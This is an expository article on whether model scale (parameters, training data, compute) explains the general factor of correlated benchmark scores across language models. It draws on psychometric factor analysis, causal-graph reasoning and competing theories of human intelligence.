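# Scale as an external common cause of the general factor across AI models

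## General factors and scale in language models

Language models that do well on one test, such as mathematics, usually do well on others, such as coding and history, so one number per model can summarize much of a long table of results. The general factor is the single statistical dimension that accounts for the largest share of these correlated differences between models. Researchers disagree about what it reflects. It might reflect an ability inside each model that many tasks draw on, or it might reflect scale, meaning the model's parameters, training data and training compute, since more of these could improve many separate abilities at once.

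In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children's marks in unrelated school subjects were positively correlated. Marks in classics, for example, correlated with marks in French at 0.83 and with marks in music at 0.63. He proposed that one general mental ability, which he labelled *g*, explained these correlations. Godfrey Thomson soon replied that they could arise without such an ability. The dispute continues, and it now extends to language models, whose developers choose their size and training.

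### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. In the invented example below, each score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Mathematics | History | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 |

To compare columns, an analyst first standardises them by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. The standardised score, z, is the number of standard deviations a model lies above or below the average on that test. The correlation between two tests is the sum over all N models of the products of their standardised scores, divided by N − 1. It runs from −1 to 1. In the example, mathematics and coding correlate at 0.99, mathematics and history at 0.85, and history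 and coding at 0.79. The history correlations are lower because model C beats model D in history but loses to it in the other two subjects. All three correlations are positive, so the table has a positive manifold, meaning that all tests in the battery correlate positively with one another. The difficulty of the tests does not affect this, since adding twenty points to every model's coding score would not change any correlation.

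Analysts reduce such correlations to one dimension in two ways, which reports often conflate. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that has the largest possible variance, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is called the first principal component. The method assumes nothing about where the scores came from, and the component includes some of the noise in each test along with whatever the tests share.

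A latent factor, by contrast, belongs to a hypothesis about how the scores arise. In its simplest form the hypothesis is

z_j = λ_j f + e_j

where z_j is a model's standardised score on test j, f is its unobserved position on the factor, and e_j is everything peculiar to test j, measurement error included. The number λ_j is the loading of test j, which measures how strongly the test's scores move with the factor. If f also has a variance of 1 and the e terms are uncorrelated with f and with one another, the correlation between tests j and k must equal λ_j λ_k. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for instance, imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst searches for loadings that reproduce the whole set of observed correlations, and can find that one factor fails to do so. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the average of the squared loadings is the factor's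 share of the variance in the battery.

The arithmetic is simplest when all k tests correlate with one another at the same value r. The first component then weights every test equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r: each test contributes 1 from its correlation with itself and r from its correlation with each of the k − 1 others. (In matrix terms, this is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix when r is positive; the remaining k − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r.) The standardised tests have a total variance of k, so the first component's share is

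(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If twelve tests all correlate at 0.5, the first principal component explains (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54%, of the variance. If the tests are uncorrelated, it still explains 1/12, about 8%, because the twelve components share the variance equally. Under the latent factor hypothesis, k tests that all correlate at r have loadings of √r, and the factor's share is exactly r, or 50% in the first example. The gap between the two methods is (1 − r)/k, which shrinks as tests are added. In this simple case, a large first component therefore shows only that the correlations are high, not why they are.

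### Parameters, data, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the numbers, called weights and biases, that training adjusts to reduce prediction errors. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.56 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 7.3 billion. More parameters let a network capture more complicated patterns, provided there is enough data to learn them from.

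The training data are mostly text from the internet, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). The text covers a wide range of subjects, so a network learning to predict it gets practice in arithmetic, history and programming during the same training run.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so it often serves as a single measure of scale. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that training compute rose tenfold about every five years before 2017, when the Transformer architecture behind today's language models appeared, and has risen tenfold about every 1.2 years since.

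Scaling laws relate a model's error in predicting unseen text to its number of parameters, training data and compute. When developers raise all three in suitable proportions, the error falls smoothly along a power law. A basic version is L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, this factor would be about 0.89, so each tenfold increase would reduce the error by about 11%.

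Prediction error is only indirectly related to test scores. According to Kearns, Owen found in 2024 that an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fits test scores best: score = σ(β log C + α), where C is the model's compute and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constants α and β differ between tests, but a model's C is the same for all of them. Scores on some tests also rise abruptly. On one modular arithmetic task, small models fail almost completely, and accuracy starts to climb only beyond roughly 10²² operations of training compute.

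Some developers get more capability from the same amount of training compute by using cleaner data, better architectures or better training methods. Effective scale is scale adjusted for this efficiency. Parameter count is only a rough measure of it, since two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

### The general factor in samples of language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) is the most detailed early analysis. On 8 March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository where developers share models and test scores. Many entries are slight variants of one another, which is a problem because factor analysis treats each row as a separate case. A hundred near-copies of one model add little information but give that model's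 scores too much weight in the correlations.

A clustering algorithm removed the most redundant entries and left 2,680. Three months later, another 264 were no longer on the site, and removing these and one model with a duplicate name left 2,415. Ilić and Gignac then treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names were within 20 single-character edits of each other. This filter left 591 models. Names are only a rough indication of whether models are related, so two variants of the same base model could both stay in the sample if their names were different enough. Still, the results were nearly the same for the 591 models, the full 2,415, and an intermediate set of 1,599 that the two researchers chose by judgement.

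Nine of the twelve tests were drawn from MMLU, a large battery of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The other three cover commonsense sentence completion, grade-school mathematics problems and ambiguous pronouns or references. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.73. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

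Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors underneath a general one, as in a standard theory of human abilities, but that model gave impossible estimates (negative variances). A single factor did not fit well either. Their final model had a general factor that loads on all twelve tests, a weaker factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra correlations between particular pairs of tests. It fitted acceptably, but they chose it after seeing where the earlier models had failed.

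In that model the general factor's loadings average 0.81, and it accounts for 65.6% of the variance in the scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in human samples. If twelve tests all correlated at 0.73, their first principal component would account for about 75% of the variance. The general factor's share is lower because the latent model assigns part of the common variance to the knowledge factor and to the paired tests, and excludes variance specific to each test. Omega hierarchical, the share of variance in the summed score on all the tests that comes from the general factor, was 0.94, against values in the mid to high 0.80s for people. It exceeds 65.6% because effects specific to individual tests partly cancel when the scores are added, while the general factor's contributions accumulate.

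Some of the gap with humans probably comes from the measurements. The tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring. Random error weakens correlations, and longer tests contain less of it. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six shortest tests, with 52 questions or fewer, the mean correlation dropped to 0.63. The battery was also narrow, since every test was verbal and three were knowledge composites that correlated at 0.98 or more. But even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence battery, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so test length and narrow content are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

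The same study found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and general factor score among 577 models with known parameter counts, after two very large outliers were removed. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is less affected by a curved relationship, was 0.62. Scores rose steeply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and then improved slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Only ten models were larger than that. The knowledge and reading factor stopped improving sooner, with essentially no association with parameter count beyond 45 billion parameters.

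Ilić and Gignac estimate that parameter count accounts for approximately 25% of the variance in the general factor (squaring 0.54 gives 29%). The large unexplained share is only weak evidence against scale as the main explanation, because the study had no usable record of how much data each model had learned from, and a large network trained on too little text gains less from its size. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whom Ilić and Gignac cite, found that getting the most from a fixed compute budget requires increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Parameter count alone therefore understates the contribution of effective scale by an unknown amount. The unexplained variance could also include real differences in ability that are unrelated to resources.

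A more recent sample gives an even stronger factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard test sets for AI), ranging from graduate-level science questions to competition mathematics, programming and the use of a computer terminal. One latent factor was sufficient and accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ran from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 on the science questions. The battery is more varied than the one from 2024, so narrow content is less likely to explain the factor. However, Haznitrama and colleagues do not report adjusting for model size or removing near-duplicates.

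Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a residual category, and computed the rank correlation between every pair. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that the spread of release dates strongly affects the correlations. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

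Two other studies found less uniform results. Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks. They named these reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and each had a different relationship to model size. The sample was small, and the three factors were positively correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed the first principal component of four benchmarks over time. The component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones, when developers had begun to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Correlations computed from four models are almost worthless, so the final drop is at most slight evidence that the factor weakens once developers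 compete on something besides scale.

The positive manifold seems well established, though the size of the general factor depends on which models and tests are included. How to interpret the factor is much less settled. Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share an underlying efficiency in processing information, which is a claim about what happens within a model. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity from any single capacity that might cause it, and lists other possible sources, including overlapping training data and the fact that later models are better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. According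 to the essay, benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

Scale is a further possibility, since a larger budget could improve many abilities without a developer working on any one of them. It might act directly on each task's circuit (the set of components inside the network that together carry out one function), or it might improve one mechanism that every task uses. Either arrangement can produce high correlations, because all these statistics come from comparing models. If all but one model were removed from the data, the correlations and the general factor would disappear, although the remaining model would work exactly as before. This leaves open what differences between models reveal about the inside of one model.

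## External causes, shared mechanisms and differences between individuals

A common cause makes two or more things vary together, even when they don't influence each other. Farms that get more rain tend to harvest more wheat and more barley, although neither crop affects the other. If scale explains the general factor, parameters, data and compute correspond to the rain, and the circuits for different tasks correspond to the crops.

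In 1956 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described how a common cause can screen off its effects from each other. If the cause is the only source of the association between them, they are not associated among cases where the cause has the same value. Suppose a hundred small models and a hundred large ones take two tests. Each small model has a 20% chance of passing either test, each large model has an 80% chance, and the two results are independent for models of the same size. On average, half of all the models pass each test, and 34% pass both (4% of the small models and 64% of the large ones). A model that passes the first test therefore has a 68% chance of passing the second, while a model that fails it has a 32% chance. Among the large models alone, the chance of passing the second test is 80% whether or not the model passed the first.

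Factor models assume what psychometricians call local independence, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) explain in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. People with the same position on the latent variable should have statistically independent test scores. In the equation z_j = λ_j f + e_j, this means that the e terms do not correlate. A factor that fits well therefore behaves as a common cause would, but the fit does not identify the cause. The analyst has searched for any unobserved variable that would make the scores independent, and this could be scale, a mechanism inside the models, or a blend of several things. Even the number of latent variables can be uncertain. Borsboom and colleagues show two diagrams, one with a single latent variable and one with two correlated ones, that imply exactly the same correlations between tests.

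### Unified mechanisms and the meaning of "external"

The main rival to the scale account is that the common cause lies inside the models, in a unified internal mechanism. This is a single component or process that models use for many different tasks. Differences in its quality between models change their results on all of those tasks.

A process can be necessary for a test and still explain none of the differences in scores. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, illustrate this with a puzzle in which shapes of three colours and three sizes follow a rule. Solving it takes colour vision, but differences in colour vision do not affect scores in a healthy population, because nearly everyone sees colours well enough. A completely colour-blind person who had worked out the rule for size would still have to guess between three answers. Among people with partly impaired colour vision,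 colour vision might explain much of the variation in scores.

Language models also have components that every task needs, such as the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. Destroying this layer would ruin every score. But if it works equally well in all models, it contributes nothing to the correlations between tests and fails the second condition. Researchers can show that tasks share a component by damaging it and finding that every score falls. To connect the component with the general factor, they would also have to show that better models have a better version of it.

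The third condition can fail even if quality varies. A model that can track 200,000 tokens has no advantage over one that can track 20,000 if every test question is a hundred tokens long. Some components could also meet all three conditions without being of much interest. For example, a model that never states its answer in the required format will fail most automatically marked tests, whatever it knows. If one component controlled answer format, it would count as a unified internal mechanism, but few people would call it general intelligence.

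An external common cause lies outside the mechanisms that solve tasks, but it can still be a property of the model. Training data and training compute clearly qualify, because developers use them before the model takes any test and the finished model runs without them. Parameter count is a less obvious case, because it is a property of the finished model and the circuits that solve tasks are made of parameters. But the count is not itself a mechanism for solving equations or recalling dates. Developers also normally choose it before training starts, when no circuits exist yet, so it comes before the circuits in the causal order. A larger count can then leave more room for each circuit.

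Psychologists have proposed similar causes for people. According to Kovacs and Conway, Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of *g*, denied that it was a mental process, since a process can be discovered by observing one person and a factor requires observing several. He suspected that *g* reflected a property common to all mental operations, such as their speed. Like scale, speed could affect every ability without being an ability itself. The evidence for particular candidates is modest. Kovacs and Conway describe the integrity of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only 10% of the variance in the general factor.

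It may be unclear whether some effects of scale come from an external cause or a unified mechanism. In a Transformer, every layer reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers for each token. The length of this list helps determine the parameter count, and a longer list lets more circuits pass on information without interfering with one another. The length could be regarded as the amount of room each circuit has, which would make it an external cause, or as the quality of a channel that every task uses, which would make it a unified mechanism. The definitions do not determine which classification is correct.

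### Three causal graphs

A causal graph represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows. Scale, circuits and scores could fit together in three ways:

- Independent pathways: scale → circuit for task j → score on task j, with a separate path for each task.
- Common pathway: scale → one shared mechanism → scores on all tasks.
- Mixture: scale affects the shared mechanism and also affects some or all of the separate circuits directly.

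Suppose a developer trains a model on ten times as much text. If the extra text acts through independent pathways, the model gets better at arithmetic because the text contains more sums, and better at history because it contains more accounts of the past. Damage to the arithmetic circuit would then leave its knowledge of history intact. If the extra text acts through a common pathway, it improves one mechanism that raises both scores. Anything else that improved this mechanism would also raise both scores, even if the developer spent no more on the model.

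Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, give a general condition that shows what a pure common pathway requires:

f(Y | Z = z) = f(Y | Z = z, X = x)

Y stands for the test scores, Z for a latent variable, X for another variable, and f for a probability distribution. If the condition holds, X can affect the scores only through Z. Let X be scale and Z the quality of the shared mechanism. Two models with equally good mechanisms should then have the same expected score on every test, even if one is ten times larger. In a mixture, the larger model would still do better on some tests. Statistical tests of the pathways use consequences of this condition.

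The graphs also differ in which variable must be held fixed to make the scores independent of one another. With independent pathways and no other common cause, holding scale fixed is enough. With a common pathway, the shared mechanism must be held fixed, unless scale completely determines its quality. If models of equal scale can differ in the quality of this mechanism, perhaps because some had a better training method, their scores on different tests will still tend to rise and fall together.

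This gives researchers a possible way to tell the graphs apart, but it can fail in two ways. If scale completely determined the quality of the mechanism, the two variables would carry the same information, and test scores alone could not distinguish a common pathway from independent ones. Researchers would have to look inside the models, or alter the mechanism while leaving scale unchanged. Also, correlations that remain among models of equal scale do not prove that a shared mechanism exists, because cleaner training data could improve many separate circuits at once.

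Kovacs and Conway argue that if a person used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, a brain injury could not impair just one of them. Since injuries sometimes impair verbal skills and spare spatial ones, or the reverse, they conclude that no general ability exists. This conclusion seems too strong. If each skill relied on both a shared mechanism and specialised parts, damage to a specialised part would also lower one score and leave the shared mechanism intact. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge a similar reply, that the losses occur only in specific abilities, but think the neurological evidence as a whole makes a general ability unlikely.

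### Differences between people and causes within a person

All three graphs describe what makes models differ. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a factor found by comparing people also describes something that happens within each person.

Borsboom and colleagues think it is defensible to say that differences in general intelligence between people cause differences in their expected test scores. The differences in intelligence would precede the differences in scores and vary with them, and without differences in intelligence the scores would not differ. But Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model cannot support the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers, because a cause has to vary along with its effect and the standard factor model gives each person one fixed position on the factor.

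According to Borsboom and colleagues, to say that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent is to compare him with other people. To show what this comparison leaves out, they imagine the steps he takes to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and general intelligence is not one of them. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13.

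Variation in height has the same effect within a person as between people. Platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf, just as replacing him with a taller person would. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues also describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which the factor structure of scores over time differed from person to person. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people extremely well, even when most individuals had some other structure.

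The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to this position in 2015, and Borsboom (2015) summarises and answers his objection in *What is causal about individual differences?*. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, the effect of a cause is what would happen if someone intervened to change that cause. Weinberger argues that a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of that population, and ultimately in at least one person. If *g* causes test scores, then changing John's intelligence must change John's scores. He compares this with smoking, which could not cause cancer in a population without causing it in at least one person.

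Borsboom replies that a person's position on a factor, unlike whether they smoke, is defined relative to other people. If John's score on *g* is 1, this means only that 84% of the population are below him. An intervention could reduce his score to 0 by impairing him, or by raising the population's average by one standard deviation while leaving him unchanged. His standardised test scores would fall by the same amount either way. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali would not have won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France with the same ride if another cyclist had been faster.

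The reply shows that a causal claim about differences between people need not be a claim about processes within a person. But this reading may not be useful, and Borsboom himself calls it unsatisfying. People who look for genes for intelligence, or for its basis in the brain, clearly want to explain more than how John ranks against other people.

Scale, like smoking and height, is a property that an individual has independently of others. A model with seven billion parameters would still have seven billion if every other model disappeared. The claim that scale causes differences in many test scores therefore implies that a single model should do better on many tests if it is trained with the same methods and a larger budget. Developers can test this by training the model again, but researchers can't raise the same person again with a larger brain. A model's position on the general factor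 is still relative to other models. The best model of 2023 had a high position among its contemporaries but would have a low one among the models of 2026, even though the model itself has not changed.

Two variables can even be related in opposite ways between individuals and within them. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing as an example. Faster typists usually make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but a person forced to speed up makes more. Similarly, a newer language model may be both faster and more accurate than an older one, while cutting a model's reasoning short to speed it up could make it less accurate.

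Statistical results from comparisons between individuals carry over directly to changes within an individual only if the same process governs every individual and there is no trend over time. A model in training violates the second requirement because the developer is trying to improve it. A factor calculated from successive snapshots of one training run therefore need not match the general factor across finished models. Comparisons between individuals can still help explain what happens inside them, and Borsboom and Haslbeck do not conclude otherwise. Such comparisons provided much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

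### Body size and brain size

Bodies give a clear example of a general factor across separate parts. If a biologist measures the limbs, skulls and hearts of many animals, the measurements correlate, because large animals have large parts. In 1963 the biologist Pierre Jolicoeur proposed summarising such data with the first principal component of the logarithms of the measurements. Logarithms are convenient because the size of a part, y, is often roughly a power of body size, s:

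y = b s^a, so log y = log b + a log s

Each part has its own exponent a, and parts with larger exponents have larger weights in the first component. If all k parts grew in exact proportion, every weight would equal 1/√k.

Heart size and thighbone length have a strong common factor, even though the heart does not need the thighbone to pump blood. Shared mechanisms, such as hormones that reach many tissues, help the organs grow, but an organ can then work without sharing a part with the others. Similarly, one training algorithm adjusts the weights of every circuit in a language model, but the circuits could still work separately afterwards. The analogy is limited because Jolicoeur's method deals with the size of organs, while test scores measure performance. The comparison shows that separate parts can produce a general factor, but gives no evidence about whether a language model's circuits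 are separate.

Brain size in primates is a closer but more disputed comparison. In 2007 Robert Deaner, Karin Isler, Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik tested how well several measures of brain size predicted the overall ranking of primate genera on cognitive tasks. Absolute brain size did better than the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The result resembles the effect of scale on language models, but it is consistent with all three graphs. A larger brain may have more neurons for each of many separate abilities, or a larger region that many tasks use.

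Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the wider evidence on animals in 2017 and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers still had to validate this interpretation of the statistical factor, especially in primates. Comparisons between species are also weakened because closely related monkeys, like the near-copies of one model in Ilić and Gignac's original download, are not independent cases. Researchers also cannot assign brain sizes to species at random, whereas developers can train otherwise similar models at several scales.

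### Overlapping and interacting abilities

Three theories of human intelligence also explain the positive manifold without a single general ability. They differ from the scale account, and from one another, in whether they require the tests to share parts.

Thomson's sampling theory of 1916 requires shared parts. He supposed that the mind contains a large number of small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Let there be N elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and let a test score be the sum of the elements that the test uses. If test 1 uses each element with probability p₁ and test 2 uses each with probability p₂, they use about Np₁ and Np₂ elements, and these numbers are also the variances of the two scores. The tests have about Np₁p₂ elements in common. Only these contribute to the covariance, so the correlation is

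r = Np₁p₂ / √(Np₁ × Np₂) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 elements, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.32, the tests use 500 and 320 elements and share 160, so their correlation is 160/√(500 × 320), or 0.4. A single factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂, about 0.71 and 0.57, gives the same correlation. Thomson's elements therefore produce the same correlations as a general factor, apart from chance variation in the samples, although no element is general. Kovacs and Conway cite mathematical work showing that no statistical method can distinguish sampling from a real general factor.

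In Thomson's model, if every test uses the same proportion p of the elements, the correlation between any two tests is p. To reproduce the mean correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data, each test would have to use 73% of the pool. This is conceivable for language models, since in many of them nearly every parameter takes part in calculating every token. But a parameter can take part without noticeably affecting the answer. If the tests had no elements in common, the correlation would be zero in Thomson's model but could still be high under independent pathways, because scale would improve the separate circuits together.

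*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections to sampling that Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should use few elements. Repeating digits in their original order correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some apparently unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Finally, brain damage can cause very specific losses. These objections are weak against independent pathways. A narrow test would have a high loading if its circuit improved strongly with scale, and damage to one circuit should cause a specific loss.

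Van der Maas and colleagues propose an alternative called mutualism, in which abilities help one another to develop. They compare the mind to a lake where the species benefit from one another's presence. Healthy lakes would then do well on many measures at once, without any single quality that made them healthy. The growth of each cognitive process follows the equation

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

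where the sum covers all the other processes. The level of process i is x_i, a_i controls how fast it grows, and K_i is the limit that it would reach by itself. M_ij measures how much process j helps process i. People differ in their growth rates and limits, but M is the same for everyone.

Growth stops when each x_i equals K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j. If two processes help each other equally, by an amount m between 0 and 1, the final level of process 1 is (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²), and swapping K₁ and K₂ gives the final level of process 2. Each final level therefore depends partly on the other process's limit. If the limits K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, the final levels correlate at 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.47 when m is 0.25.

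Under mutualism, tests need not share parts to correlate. Each could measure a different process, provided that the processes helped one another earlier. The equation can also represent independent pathways, with every M_ij set to zero. Each process then reaches its own limit K_i, and the levels correlate only if the limits do. A larger training budget could raise all the limits together.

Mutualism and independent pathways make different predictions about transfer between subjects. If practice in programming helps a model learn mathematics, as mutualism proposes, removing programs from the training data should lower its mathematics scores, even if the amount of mathematical text and the size of the model stay the same. If the pathways are purely independent, removing programs should not lower those scores. Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning transfers strongly enough between distant subjects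 in people to produce the positive manifold. They also point out that very simple cognitive tasks do not correlate with one another in adults, although mutualism predicts that they would. Transfer may well be stronger in language models, where training on every subject changes the same weights.

Process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway's own proposal, also requires tests to share processes, but no single process has to appear in every test. In its simplest form, test A might use processes 1 and 2, test B processes 2 and 3, and test C processes 1 and 3. If the processes are independent and vary equally, and each score is the sum of two of them, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, which gives a positive manifold even though no process is common to all three tests.

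In the full theory, the overlapping parts are mainly executive processes, which keep a goal in mind or suppress a tempting mistake. In one of Kovacs and Conway's examples, people choose the next number after 2, 4, 8 from the options 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 first and have to reject the doubling rule before they can find the answer, 14, which follows from the differences 2, 4 and 6. A matrix puzzle made of shapes can require the same kind of restraint, so the two tests correlate despite their different content.

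Kovacs and Conway also assume that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. They treat the chance of solving an item as the product of the chances of meeting its separate demands. Raising the chance of meeting the spatial demand from 60% to 90% therefore increases the chance of success from 18% to 27% for someone with a 30% chance of meeting the executive demand, and from 54% to 81% for someone with a 90% chance. Because weak executive processes reduce the effect of differences in specific skills on success, the theory predicts a stronger general factor in less able groups, and many studies of people have found this pattern. The decline that Krakauer reported in newer language models is consistent with this prediction, but his samples were too small to support the theory.

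Kovacs and Conway treat *g* as a summary of the correlations, much as socioeconomic status summarises income and education. In a reply, *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, Deary, Cox and Ritchie ask whether processes inferred from mental tests correspond to processes in the brain. The same question applies to language models, but researchers can record and change the activity inside a network while it works on a task, so they can look for overlap between circuits directly instead of inferring it from the scores.

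## The argument from scale, premise by premise

The case for scale as the source of the general factor has four premises:

1. The models in the comparison differ greatly in scale.
2. More scale improves the circuits behind nearly every test.
3. Among models of equal scale, the quality of one circuit does little to predict the quality of another.
4. Different tests use different circuits.

If all four premises are true, larger models do better on most tests. The tests then correlate positively across models, and a general factor appears even though no component is used in all tasks. The premises describe the graph with independent pathways. Each premise is at best approximately true, so it matters how inaccurate they can be before the conclusion fails.

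### How much models differ in scale

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. To estimate the effect of compute, they converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). With developer and release period held fixed, ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. A 1,321-fold difference is about 3.12 factors of ten, so it adds about 2.5, enough to raise a score from 20% to 75%.

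Even so, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Scale therefore varied enough to have a large effect, but the rest of the variation came from the developer, the release period and peculiarities of individual models.

A comparison of only the leading models might cover a much narrower range of scales. If every model had the same scale, scale could not explain any of the correlations, and a strong general factor would need another cause. Outsiders can't easily check how much these models differ in scale because many developers keep the size of their best models secret.

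Krakauer ran a related check using release dates. On five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models. When he subtracted the trend over time from each score, the share fell to 77%. He also analysed two shorter periods separately, with seven models in each, and the component explained 92% in the first and 77% in the second. In his view, the fact that the component still explains most of the variance is the best evidence that the factor is more than a statistical by-product of later models being better.

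But models released at about the same time can differ greatly in scale. The first of his periods includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed but which is almost certainly much larger. Removing the effect of release date therefore leaves much of the effect of scale. The samples of seven are also very small.

If scale produces the correlations, they should be weaker among models that are closer in scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives an example with a single test, a set of yes-or-no reading questions called BoolQ. In one collection of models, with at most a billion parameters each, BoolQ scores showed no trend as the models got better at predicting text. A trend appeared in another collection, which covered a wider range of prediction errors. A narrow sample can therefore hide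 the effect of scale on a test.

### Tests that improve little or get worse

In an online debate about whether AI systems have anything like an IQ, one side argued that they have no general factor because their abilities arrive in an odd order. For example, language models could write essays before they could reliably count the letters in a word. Some participants replied that a general factor follows naturally from scaling laws, since models keep improving as developers add parameters and data. They also discussed *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), which covered 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. Ilić found a factor that accounted for 85% of the variance and correlated at 0.48 with model size. One participant objected that many of the models were probably variants of the same base model.

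The order in which abilities appear is not good evidence against a general factor, because it depends mostly on how difficult the tasks are, which correlations don't measure. But the reply from scaling laws is also incomplete. A model's average error in predicting text can fall while particular abilities stagnate or get worse, especially if little of the text depends on them. Scaling laws therefore imply a positive manifold only if lower error also leads to higher scores on nearly every test.

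Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this happens. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell, rose before falling, moved erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. This is a serious problem for forecasting scores, but less so for the argument from scale, because a score that jumps suddenly still correlates with scale if the models above the jump are the larger ones. Only tasks with no trend or a downward one clearly count against the premise.

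The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task called hindsight neglect, on which larger models do worse. The model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt starts with solved examples in which the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The final question is about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds, such as a bad bet that won. Small models score at about chance level, but beyond roughly 10²² operations of training compute, models start to do worse than chance. Larger models are probably better at picking up the misleading pattern in the examples.

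Such reversals also occur in ordinary benchmarks. According to *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On these 115 problems, small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the study selected problems on which larger models did worse, and some will have qualified by chance.

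Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for cases where a smaller model beat a larger one among 19 models that take both images and text. They made 10,434 comparisons, each between a smaller and a larger model from the same family on one category of questions. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of them, or 3.6%. This count leaves out cases where the smaller model led by fewer than five questions.

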